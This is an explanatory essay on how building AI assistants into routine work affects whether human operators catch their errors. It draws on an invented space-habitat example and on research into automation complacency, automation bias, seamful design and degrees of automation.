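# Building AI into Routine Work While Keeping Operators Able to Notice Its Errors

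## What is seamless AI integration, and what can an operator then miss?

Seamless integration means building an AI system into a workflow so that people receive and use its output with little or no separate step. Examples range from a phone that corrects a word mid-sentence to a program that drafts a laboratory's daily report. The operator is the person who uses the output and answers for the result, whether an astronaut, a scientist, a manager or a controller. Such a system saves the most effort when the operator no longer has to think about it, but the operator may then also stop noticing when it is wrong.

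In an invented example, six people live in a sealed habitat on a long mission, with little or delayed help from outside. About 400 sensors monitor the habitat, and every day an AI assistant turns their records into a one-page status summary for the crew and mission control. For five months the summaries are good. Then the scrubber, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, starts to lose capacity. The concentration climbs by about 100 parts per million a day, from 3,000 to 4,400 over two weeks. The alarm is set at 6,000, so it doesn't sound. The assistant misses the trend because it compares each day only with the day before, and ordinary swings from sleep and exercise are three times as large as the daily climb. On the fourteenth day, anyone looking at a plot would see the rise, but the summary reads "atmosphere normal" and doesn't mention it.

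### Five ways of building the assistant in

How much the missing line matters depends on how the crew fitted the assistant into the day's work.

At its loosest the assistant is a tool that the crew member on duty consults. She opens the sensor plots, writes the summary herself, and asks the assistant for whatever is tedious, say the average humidity in each module. This saves some searching and arithmetic. She loses sight of very little, because the plots are still in front of her and the climb in carbon dioxide is on one of them. (She may miss it anyway. Four hundred plots are a lot to look at before breakfast.)

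The assistant could instead show its sentences as suggestions beside her own text. The textbook chapter *Automation* gives two everyday examples of such suggestions, a phone proposing the end of a phrase and a slide program proposing a layout. She no longer has to compose every line or remember to ask the assistant. But the suggestions start to determine what she writes about. None of them mentions carbon dioxide, and nothing on the screen shows that it is missing.

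With a pre-filled default, the whole summary is already written when she sits down. She corrects what looks wrong and signs it, which takes two minutes instead of the forty she used to spend writing. But she no longer has a reason to open the plots. She is only proofreading, and a summary can read well even when a sentence is missing.

With action after approval, the assistant does more than summarize. Because nothing looks wrong in its day-to-day comparison, it proposes postponing the scrubber's next service by ten days and waits for the operator to press a button. She no longer plans the maintenance or types the command. She sees only the proposal, not the lower-ranked options or the comparison behind it.

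In the last arrangement, the system acts unless someone cancels. At 20:00 it sends the summary to mission control and puts the new service date into effect. The operator no longer even has to press a button, but this also removes the only step that required her to look. The log is the same whether she read the page and agreed or never looked at it.

The assistant makes the same mistake in all five cases, but the number of reasons the operator has to look at the carbon dioxide plot varies. I ordered the cases by how much effort they save, which may not match how dangerous they are. For example, a button labelled "postpone scrubber service" might jog her memory when a finished summary would not.

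### Which part of the job the machine does

The five arrangements describe how the output reaches the operator. The usual terms for describing which part of the work the machine has taken over come from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In the habitat, the assistant gathers information when it reads the sensors, analyses it when it compares today's readings with yesterday's, decides when it picks a later date for the scrubber's service, and acts when it changes the schedule.

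A machine can do none, some, or all of the work in each stage. The degree of automation is how much of the whole task the machine does, counting both the stages it covers and how fully it covers each. An older scale by Sheridan and Verplank ranked automation on ten levels. A single level does not describe the habitat's pre-filled summary well, because the machine does nearly all the gathering and analysis while the crew member makes every decision.

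That combination matters because the error arose in the analysis, so requiring a human to make every decision would not prevent it. Even if the crew member decided everything herself, she could still be relying on a page that omitted the relevant fact.

Machine learning can also combine the two middle stages, analysis and decision. *Impacts of machine learning on work* applies the same four stages to information work and treats these two jointly as matching an action to a set of input conditions. If one model does both in a single pass, there may be no intermediate result to inspect. Parasuraman and colleagues warned more generally that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". In the habitat, for example, the crew member who used to read instruments now reads prose about them.

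### Silent errors, complacency and bias

The missing line is a silent error, a wrong output that looks normal and triggers no warning or failed test. After a visible failure, such as a crash or a blank atmosphere line, somebody would have opened the plots within minutes. A silent error can eventually become a visible failure. At 100 parts per million a day, the habitat's alarm sounds sixteen days after the summary of day fourteen, and by then the scrubber has been deteriorating for a month.

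An operator cannot easily guess where a modern AI system will fail from where it succeeds. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described the capabilities of leading systems as "jagged" because systems that could answer expert-level science questions still had trouble counting objects in an image and recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. These weak spots move as models improve. An assistant may miss a rising trend line even though a crew that has watched it diagnose a pump fault would reasonably expect it to notice.

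*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes an omission error, where a person takes no action because the system did not alert them, from a commission error, where a person follows the system's wrong directions. The same flaw in the assistant can produce either one. The crew member makes an omission error if she reads "atmosphere normal" and leaves the scrubber alone, and a commission error if she approves the proposal to postpone its service.

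Two habits lie behind such errors, automation complacency and automation bias. Automation complacency is checking a system less than its error rate and the stakes require, usually after it has worked well for some time. For example, the crew member stops opening the plots after five good months. Automation bias is giving the system's output more weight than other available evidence warrants. An example would be if her handheld meter showed 4,400 and she dismissed it as faulty because the summary read "normal".

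Researchers do not always distinguish complacency from automation bias in this way. Kahn and colleagues count both reduced vigilance and misplaced trust as automation bias, while Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) noted that researchers had mostly treated the two separately, and proposed a joint explanation based on attention. It found complacency when operators handle several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

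Both habits have occurred in practice. Kahn and colleagues recount that Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system in 2016 and wrote that he had grown so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Their example of bias, which doesn't involve AI, is the UK Post Office's reliance on a faulty accounting system. The Post Office trusted the software despite substantial evidence of errors, even though this meant believing that hundreds of the people who ran its branches had turned to theft, and 736 of them faced wrongful prosecution.

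It is easy to call operators complacent too freely, because complacency means checking less than the situation warrants. Suppose a daily summary omits something important once in 200 days, and checking the dozen most important plots takes ten minutes a day. A crew would then spend about 33 hours checking for each omission it caught. That is worthwhile for the air supply, but a crew that skips the check for the stock of spare socks is using its time sensibly.

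### Relying too little

Not using the assistant is also a failure. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and neglect or underuse "disuse". They wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition it detects is.

An assistant that flags everything suspicious can produce so many false alarms that few people would read each one carefully. Suppose that the crew, after its trouble with the scrubber, sets the assistant to flag every suspicious trend. A real fault occurs on one day in 200, and the assistant flags it, but it also flags 5% of the ordinary days. Over 200 days, the crew receives one true flag and about ten false ones.

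*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of operators relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so reduced their potential benefit. Kahn and colleagues also describe harm from bias against automation in a case involving the US Navy's AEGIS combat system.

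In the habitat, disuse would mean spending hours each morning reading all 400 plots by hand. A tired person would skim them, including the important one, so an unaided human is not a perfect baseline. The aim is for operators to rely on the system as much as its performance on the task warrants.

### Where "seamless" and "seamful" come from

The ideal of technology that people stop noticing owes most to Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at the research centre Xerox PARC. He and his colleagues began work in 1988 on ubiquitous computing, which *Some Computer Science Issues in Ubiquitous Computing* (Weiser, 1993) describes as spreading many computers through the physical environment while making them "effectively invisible to the user". Invisible meant that the user could attend to the task, much as a carpenter thinks about the joint more than the hammer, and a driver gives no thought to the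 twenty or thirty electric motors in a car. *The Coming Age of Calm Technology* (Weiser and Brown, 1996) later used "calm technology" for an approach to fitting such deeply embedded computing into people's lives.

Others turned the ideal into a requirement that components join without visible boundaries. Chalmers and MacColl, in *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing*, collected examples from IBM, an IEEE magazine and a European Union research initiative. They also noted that Weiser had considered seamlessness misguided. In talks in 1994 and 1995, he asked for systems with "beautiful seams". He worried that seamless integration would make tools bland, and that joining a paint program to a text editor this way would give the user only one of them or a crude patchwork. He wanted people to be able to brush some letters with the paint tool, search and replace among them with the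 editor, and then wash colour over the result, with each tool keeping its own character.

Chalmers and MacColl developed this into seamful design. In *Seamful ubiquity*, they and two researchers at Sussex challenged what they called the orthodoxy of seamless systems. Their stock example is the mobile phone. The signal bars show a physical limit of the network, and a caller can respond by walking to the window. The handover between transmitters stays hidden because users seldom want to know about it, though some phones can display it. In *Seamful Design*, Chalmers, MacColl and Bell observed that what people do with a system depends on what they perceive and understand of its sensors and internal models.

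When the aim is to catch AI errors, a seam is a point in the workflow where the operator can see that the AI acted, what it used and where its part ends. For example, printing "compared with yesterday only" after "atmosphere normal" would create a seam.

Chalmers and MacColl encountered a problem similar to the habitat's in their own experiment at a Glasgow exhibition. A visitor with a handheld computer shared the visit with two remote visitors, who could follow that person's position on a map or in a 3D model. Ultrasonic sensors located the visitor to within 0.52 metres half the time and within 1.83 metres 95% of the time, but the displays showed a precise location, which sometimes jumped by up to 2 metres. The remote visitors learned to sort out the confusion by talking. Chalmers and MacColl concluded that they had been "excessively seamless", and that showing a region might have been more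 useful than showing a point. Like that point on the map, "Atmosphere normal" looks more certain than the data behind it.

Still, they were designing museum visits, not measuring whether people caught dangerous errors. They described seamless and seamful design as two ends of a continuum and said neither is always better.

### A trade-off to test

The suspected trade-off is that integration that saves the operator more effort also lowers the catch rate, the share of the system's errors that the operator detects before they take effect. The habitat example makes this plausible, but it is invented, so it is weak evidence. The crew member could use the forty minutes she saves to study the plots, and a better assistant, one that compared fortnights, would catch slow rises that she would miss alone. Seams also take attention, and she may come to ignore a page full of caveats, as with the ten false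 flags.

Specialists have not settled the matter even for older machines. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that existing models of types and levels of automation may describe operators of complex systems poorly, and that the models' predictions often do not match real-life observations.

Experimenters could test the trade-off directly by giving two groups of crews the same summaries with the same omissions and changing only the integration, for instance by putting the plots beside the text for one group. They would count the omissions each group catches and the minutes it spends. If the group with the smoother integration catches as many omissions as the other, the trade-off does not hold for that task. If it catches fewer, the experimenters can use the difference in minutes to work out how much time each extra catch takes.

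## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

The crew in the invented habitat stopped opening the plots after five good months, but in the laboratory, people's monitoring can get worse within about twenty minutes.

### One automated job among three

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss a machine's failures. Forty people worked through four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to notice those and step in.

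The experimenters varied how steadily the routine performed. For some participants, it detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For the others, it switched between a high and a low detection rate every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were noticing far fewer of its failures than the others were. Overall, they caught about a third of the failures, while participants with the changing routine caught about four-fifths.

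The constant condition included both a good and a bad routine, so this comparison is about steadiness more than quality. Someone whose routine keeps changing has a reason to keep checking how well it works. Quality matters too. May and colleagues, also in 1993, varied the reliability and found that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the whole job by hand.

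The effect disappeared when system monitoring was the participants' only task. They then detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied, so they could see the failures on the display and knew what to do about them. With three tasks, they had to look away from the steering to check the gauges, and the steering drifts while a person looks away. When the routine seems to be working, its gauges are the obvious thing to check less often.

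This result offers little reassurance to people who plan to have one person do nothing but watch an AI system. The sessions lasted half an hour and the routine failed several times in each, whereas the habitat's assistant went five months without an important omission.

Parasuraman and Mouloua (1996) found further evidence that attention had shifted away from the automated task and could return to it. All their groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. Some participants then did the task by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed, and they caught significantly more failures afterwards. Simple tiredness is an unlikely explanation for the earlier misses, because ten more minutes of work would probably not have relieved it.

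### How unseen errors build trust

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports support for the attentional explanation given in the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010). It also describes how trust in a system could reinforce itself.

Each correct output gives the operator a little more reason to trust the system, and she begins to put less effort into checking it. Usually nothing bad follows, because the system is usually right. She has saved ten minutes with no visible harm, so she does the same the next day, and then cuts the check a little further. Researchers have called this "learned carelessness".

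Missed errors reinforce an operator's habit of not checking. If she doesn't check an output and nothing else reveals the error, she counts it as another success, so her trust rests partly on errors she failed to notice.

Operators who count unchecked work as correct can greatly overestimate a system's accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant writes 1,000 summaries and gets 10 of them wrong. An operator who checks every summary finds all 10 errors and correctly concludes that the assistant is right 99% of the time. An operator who checks one in five finds about 2. If she treats the other 800 as correct, she will think the assistant is right 99.8% of the time, which seems to justify checking even less. Dividing the 2 errors by the 200 summaries she checked would give the correct error rate of 1%, but few people keep the count of checks that this requires.

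An error that she notices lowers her trust, and Manzey and colleagues expected this effect to be much stronger than that of a correct result. Their experiments, described below, support this. A single failure reduced trust in the system by about as much as 20 correct diagnoses could restore.

Expertise doesn't reliably prevent complacency. The 2010 review reports complacency in experts as well as novices and concludes that simple practice cannot overcome it. It reaches a similar conclusion about automation bias, which it also finds in teams. This makes sense if complacency grows with experience of the machine. An expert knows more about scrubbers than a novice, but she may also have seen the assistant succeed more often, and she has at least as many other demands on her attention.

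The review's statement that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias needs qualifying, however. Letting people see a system fail seems to work better than telling them that it can fail.

### Wrong diagnoses in a simulated space capsule

Much of the evidence on that point comes from AutoCAMS, a simulator that closely resembles the habitat. It models the life support of a remote space capsule, with subsystems for oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. These run automatically until something breaks. Then a master alarm comes on, and the operator has to identify the cause and order the matching repair. The repair takes a minute, during which the operator controls the affected subsystem by hand.

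In a spacecraft simulator, an automated aid proposes a diagnosis. To verify it, the operator opens the relevant tank levels, flow readings and history graphs. Each stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then appears for ten seconds. This is slightly artificial, but it gives the experimenters a log of what each person looked at before deciding. Meanwhile, the operator must record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on a communication icon whenever it appears.

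Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used this set-up in 2008 to test whether people who follow wrong advice have failed to check it. Manzey and colleagues later reported that 21% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, compared with 75% in a companion study from the same year. The people who accepted it had generally not verified the aid's diagnoses properly, and only a minority of those who had made every necessary check accepted it. Participants who had never seen the aid fail, for example during training, relied on it more heavily without verification.

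That pattern fits the simple version of complacency, in which people stop looking and so don't see. The 2012 experiments complicated it.

In the first of these, 56 engineering students trained on the simulator for one session and returned on another day for five 40-minute blocks. Fourteen worked by hand throughout, and the other 42 had an aid during the second, third and fourth blocks. For a third of the 42, the aid only diagnosed the fault. For another third it also listed the actions to take, and for the rest it also carried out those actions once the participant confirmed. The experimenters told these 42 students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnoses.

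The aid was right about every fault until the end of the fourth block, when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Eighteen of the 42 people using the aid followed it. Of the 14 who worked by hand, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so the fault wasn't especially hard to diagnose. The wrong advice was followed by 43% of people when the aid gave only a diagnosis, 50% when it also listed actions to take, and 36% when it carried out the actions automatically. These differences were not statistically significant, but with 14 people in each group, only a large difference could have reached significance.

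Unexpectedly, the log showed that only 7 of the 18 who followed the advice had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, but followed its advice anyway.

Manzey and colleagues suspected that the 11 participants had looked at the readings without taking them in, rather than noticing the conflict and siding with the machine. The 11 had spent no longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right. Participants who caught the error had slowed down sharply at the contradictory readings, as people do when they notice a conflict.

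They tested this in a second experiment with 88 students, all using the most automated version of the aid. This time they stopped the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the participant had just seen. Eleven accepted it. Six of them had not made all the necessary checks. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly recall the readings. The nitrogen flow was much lower than standard, but three said it was at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid had been right.

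Only one person knew about all the contradictory information and still followed the aid, and he couldn't give a clear reason. So outright deference to the machine, which many people probably picture when they hear "automation bias", accounted for one error in eleven.

These are small numbers, and failing to recall a reading a minute later doesn't prove that someone never took it in. But only 4 of the 77 participants who caught the wrong diagnosis had trouble recalling what they had checked, so poor memory is a weak explanation for 4 out of 5.

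Professionals have similar lapses. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study in which airline pilots looked at their flight management system's mode indicator and still got the mode wrong. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, describes a test in which 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for lung nodules failed to report a matchbook-sized gorilla, many of them after looking straight at it. Shin finds that AI models given a narrow task can similarly fail to mention dangers.

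In the habitat, then, it may not be enough to put the carbon dioxide plot on the crew member's screen, or even to get her to open it. She has to look at it as though it might not match the summary.

### What one earlier failure did

The second experiment also varied participants' experience with the aid before the critical wrong diagnosis. Half had already seen the aid fail once, at the start of the session. Within each half, some then received 5 correct diagnoses before the critical failure, and others received 20.

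| Correct diagnoses just before the critical failure | Followed the wrong advice, no earlier failure seen | Followed the wrong advice, one earlier failure seen |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

One early failure cut the rate of wrong acceptances by about three-quarters. It also led people to check more thoroughly. In the longer sessions, participants who had seen the failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings before accepting a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for those who hadn't.

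Trust dropped sharply after the early failure and slowly recovered as the aid got later faults right, but people kept checking at close to the same high level. A trust questionnaire given late in the session would therefore have missed most of the benefit.

The experiment gave less support to the other half of the loop, in which success steadily erodes checking. This predicts that people will be more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5. But among those without an earlier failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong advice after 5 correct diagnoses and only 3 of 22 after 20, although the difference could easily be chance. Perhaps participants had already settled on a level of trust during practice, when the aid never failed. Or perhaps two hours is too short. Manzey and colleagues point out that these effects develop over months and years in real work, and that their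 experiment had to fit them into a few hours.

AutoCAMS also differs from the case of the missing line in the summary. An alarm always alerted participants that something was wrong, so they only had to decide what, and the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair order. The experiments therefore tested commission errors that soon became visible, and people learned from them. An operator whose assistant silently omits a trend gets no alarm before the error or red light after it. She would notice fewer failures and have fewer chances to learn from them, so their protective effect may be weaker.

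The aid was still worth having in the laboratory. During the three blocks of the first experiment in which some participants had the aid, they got nearly all ordinary faults right at the first attempt, compared with about 91% for participants working by hand. Over 19 faults, 18 of them ordinary and one that the aid misdiagnosed, participants made roughly 0.4 wrong first repairs each with the aid and 1.7 by hand. If people kept accepting 43% of wrong diagnoses, the aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before it increased the total number of wrong repairs. People might well check the aid more closely if it failed that often.

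### Rare errors are easy to miss even without a machine

People also overlook rare things when there is nobody and nothing to trust. In visual search, this is called the prevalence effect.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a task resembling luggage screening, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, and no automated aid had told anyone that the images were safe.

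Two habits probably contribute. A person who searches images of bags and rarely finds a target learns to give up on each image sooner. She also comes to expect the next image to be empty, so she wants stronger evidence before she reports a target. She can develop both habits without any belief about the competence of the people who packed the bags.

The same thing could happen to someone who reviews an AI system's output. If one summary in 200 leaves out something important, she will read many good summaries before she reaches a bad one. Even if she distrusts the system and reads every line, she may miss the omission because she has grown used to finding nothing.

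A more reliable system usually earns more trust and also makes fewer errors, but an experiment could vary the two separately to test which one makes people stop checking. If trust is the cause, telling reviewers that a person wrote the summaries should change how many errors they catch, even when the number of errors stays the same. If the rarity of errors is the cause, the label should make little difference, and adding more errors for reviewers to find should help.

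The older experiments give some indication that rarity isn't the only reason people miss failures. In the 1993 flight simulation, the changing routine alternated between two levels of reliability, and each constant routine stayed at one of those levels. Averaged over both constant groups, participants had about as many failures to find as those with the changing routine but found far fewer, so the number of failures can't explain the difference. In the second AutoCAMS experiment, a longer run of correct diagnoses didn't raise the rate of missed errors, though a run of 20 is very short compared with a search in which 99 images out of 100 are empty.

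The distinction matters most when someone proposes a remedy. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" addresses trust but doesn't make reading 199 good summaries any less dull.

### The job that automation leaves over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers often regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators with the rest, an arbitrary collection that nobody designed as a job for a person.

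After a job is automated, the operator usually still has to watch the automation in case it goes wrong and take over when it does. Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to watching and that automation makes them worse at taking over, because they get less practice at controlling the process. The designer automates the job because the machine does it better than the operator, but then asks her to judge whether the machine is doing it properly.

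Checking is also harder when the machine uses more information than a person can handle, or decides faster. The operator cannot redo its reasoning in real time, so she can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. For example, a one-page summary of 400 sensors that says "atmosphere normal" can look acceptable even when it is wrong.

Parasuraman and Riley later used the phrase "automation abuse" for a closely related failing, in which designers automate functions and managers install the result without due regard for human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product. They thought this could encourage both overreliance on the automation and neglect of it. On this view, if a crew member misses the scrubber's decline, whoever decided that her job was to proofread is partly responsible.

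Bainbridge supported her argument with research on vigilance, the ability to keep watch for events that seldom happen. The research suggested that even a highly motivated person can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour when watching a source where little happens. The essay *Attention-Boosting Protocols* illustrates this with an anecdote from its writer's time as a page in a legislative assembly. The job was to watch for ministers who wanted water or documents, and the writer became drowsy after about twenty minutes.

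Grier (2003) suggests that people miss signals because prolonged effort drains their capacity to attend, rather than because monitoring is so easy that they get bored. Vigilance tasks impose a substantial workload, and people who perform them report worse moods, restlessness, fatigue, sleepiness and headaches as the watch goes on. A manager who sees someone sitting quietly in front of a screen might think she has a light duty and give her a few others. The 1993 experiment suggests that her monitoring would then get worse.

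Bainbridge's argument and the 1993 experiment don't fit together perfectly, because the participants who only had to monitor did it very well. The most likely explanation is that they had plenty to find and only 30 minutes to get tired. With a highly reliable system, operators instead have to keep a long watch in which almost nothing happens. They may therefore neglect the automation if they have other work, or tire of watching it if they don't.

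### When it is reasonable not to look

Checking a reliable system less often can be sensible, so a missed error alone doesn't prove complacency. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), the psychologist Neville Moray and his coauthor Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often she should have looked. A person with several things to watch cannot watch all of them continuously. Even if she divides her attention in the best possible way, she will look only occasionally at a reliable system and will sometimes miss a failure.

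A simple model shows why. Suppose errors arise at an average rate of λ per hour and each does harm worth h per hour until someone finds it. A check costs c and finds any error that is present. An operator who checks every T hours spends c/T per hour on checking. An error waits half an interval on average before she finds it, so the harm comes to about λhT/2 per hour. The total is smallest when

T = √(2c / λh).

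If the system becomes 100 times more reliable, its error rate λ falls to a hundredth and the best interval between checks becomes 10 times as long, so an operator is right to check a tenth as often. If the stakes rise a hundredfold, she should check 10 times as often.

Even the best checking schedule lets some errors through. Suppose a crew has time for only one check an hour, and a certain kind of error takes effect 15 minutes after it appears. A check will fall within those 15 minutes only a quarter of the time, so the crew would catch 25% of such errors before they took effect, even if it never became complacent. Reminders to stay vigilant wouldn't raise that rate. The crew would need more people, a quicker way to check or a slower process.

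This objection applies to the 1993 results. People with the constant routine missed more failures, but the detection rate alone doesn't show that they should have looked more often. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to supply a standard for how often people should look. They modelled a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks. They then applied the model to previously reported data.

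The results partly supported each side. In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, the best way to sample the displays was the same however reliable the automation was, so high reliability alone did not justify looking less. (The formula above gives a different answer because it uses a different cost function.) Participants with the constant, highly reliable routine monitored less efficiently than the model recommended, but they became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient, and Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that their data did not fit the usual explanation for the poor monitoring.

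Bahner and her colleagues answered Moray differently. In AutoCAMS, experimenters can list the checks a person must make to confirm or reject each diagnosis. An easy fault requires opening two readings, a harder one three or four, and the hardest two readings and two test interventions. The experimenters divided the number of checks each participant made by the number the diagnosis required. By this measure, participants are complacent if they skip any required check and not otherwise, regardless of whether the aid or their own answer is right.

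By this standard, the participants in the first 2012 experiment did rather well. They made 93.5% of the necessary checks on average, and this rate did not decline over the blocks. They did sample useful but inessential readings less often as the blocks went on. Manzey and colleagues describe this as improved efficiency, and Moray would surely have agreed. An observer who only counted clicks would have seen checking decline and might have called it complacency.

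Participants made 97.6% of the necessary checks for the easiest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. The drop was concentrated among people whose aid carried out the repair for them, and the checks they skipped were mostly test interventions, which took the most effort. So people do skip necessary checks, especially laborious ones, but less than the usual talk of complacency might suggest.

The measure only partly addresses Moray's point. "Needed" here means needed for certainty, regardless of how much time the operator has. Someone with two other tasks could reasonably decide that 93% is enough for an aid that has been right all day. The experimenters can reply that they explicitly told participants to verify the diagnoses, and that participants with an aid identified a fault in under half a minute on average, so thorough checking took little time. That is a good reply for AutoCAMS, but it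 would be harder to make for a summary of 400 sensors, where nobody has written down which plots would be enough to confirm "atmosphere normal".

A bigger weakness is that the measure only counts how often people check. It gives a perfect score to the 11 people in the first experiment who opened every necessary reading and still followed the wrong advice. They sampled often enough by any reasonable standard, so neither Moray's objection nor complacency, in the strict sense of checking too little, explains their error.

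While the aid was right, the people who later missed its error spent about as long on each reading as those who caught it, and made similar checks. The time they spent differed only after the aid went wrong, so a supervisor could not have used the earlier records to predict who would miss the error.

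## Does smoother integration itself make errors harder to catch?

Divided attention, misplaced trust and the rarity of errors can lead operators to miss them. A smoother assistant might make these problems worse, but "smoother" can mean different things. The habitat's assistant could take over more of the job, rescheduling the scrubber's service as well as summarising the sensors. It could do the same job but stop asking the crew member to approve each step. Or it could just write a page of clear prose instead of clipped notes. A new version of a product often makes all three changes at once, so it is hard to tell which one matters.

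Since at least the 1990s, experimenters have compared machines that do more of a job with machines that do less. The evidence on approvals comes from records of how programmers use AI agents and from one large test by a company that sells such an agent. The idea that polished writing hides errors still rests mostly on argument.

### When the machine does more of the job

People who leave a task to a machine may lose situation awareness, which means knowing the current state of things, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested this with a navigation task that participants did with the help of an expert system, a program that gives advice in place of a human specialist. When the expert system failed, lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. Participants lost less awareness when they had kept more control over the task. Endsley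 and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from actively working things out to passively taking them in.

In the habitat, a crew member who schedules the scrubber's service herself has to work out how fast the scrubber is wearing. If the assistant proposes a date, she only has to decide whether it sounds reasonable.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues compare the suspected trade-off of a higher degree of automation (DOA) to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. Giving a machine more of the work should improve results and make the job easier while the machine functions, but make results worse when it fails. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

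Few of the experiments had reported how large their effects were, so the four researchers combined rankings instead. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, counting conditions as tied if their results didn't differ by a statistically significant amount. They then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for the same order.

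| Outcome | Experiments | Average agreement with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that operators reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The +0.51 means that more automation usually went with better routine performance, not that performance improved by 51%. Reported workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and showed no relationship in four. Situation awareness fell in five, rose in two and showed no relationship in four.

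The statistical evidence is also weaker than the researchers' phrase "fairly conclusively" suggests. They used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, and got a p-value of 0.03 for performance after a breakdown. With two-tailed tests, which look for an effect in either direction, that value would be about 0.06, and only the improvement in routine performance would pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

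Performance after a breakdown dropped much more when the automation chose the action as well as analysing information. In six experiments that compared conditions on either side of that boundary, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The researchers suggested that operators stay familiar with the situation by choosing actions themselves. In the habitat, the assistant crosses this boundary when it proposes postponing the service instead of only summarising the air readings.

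The −0.90 is weak evidence, though. Going by the results for the individual experiments, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and Manzey was an author of both. One was the first of the 2012 AutoCAMS experiments.

A further problem is that a breakdown in these experiments meant the automation stopped altogether and people had to take over by hand. Because that failure was visible, the experiments did not test whether people notice errors. Results on taking over and on catching errors can differ. In AutoCAMS, students whose aid did more of the work performed worse when they had to return to manual control, but they were not significantly more likely to follow its wrong diagnosis.

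The situation awareness results are more relevant to this question because they include cases where people missed a problem the automation hadn't flagged or followed its wrong advice. But the meta-analysis combined these errors with questionnaires and tests of what people knew, so it doesn't show how often people caught the automation's errors.

Li, Wickens and colleagues studied a task closer to spaceflight, controlling a simulated robotic arm in routine and abnormal conditions. The meta-analysis included a then unpublished experiment by the same four researchers, probably this one. That experiment had the most extreme pattern of the 18, in which more automation always came with better routine performance, lower workload and worse situation awareness.

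The meta-analysis found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks. It therefore gave little support to the medium degree that some earlier experimenters had recommended as the best compromise. The researchers advised that operators should keep some part in both choosing and carrying out actions if taking over by hand matters. This is sensible advice for a crew that depends on its air supply, even if the evidence for a sharp boundary is thin.

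### Nuclear operators who kept track

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning argued that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind, so results from one may not predict what happens in the other. They used an experiment in a nuclear power plant simulator to see whether the trade-off held for professionals.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report that licensed crews followed realistic procedures to test a plant's pressure relief system, using a computerised procedure system with one manual and three automated settings. Contrary to the prediction, the crews' situation awareness increased with the degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning also found neither the expected change in workload nor worse performance when something failed.

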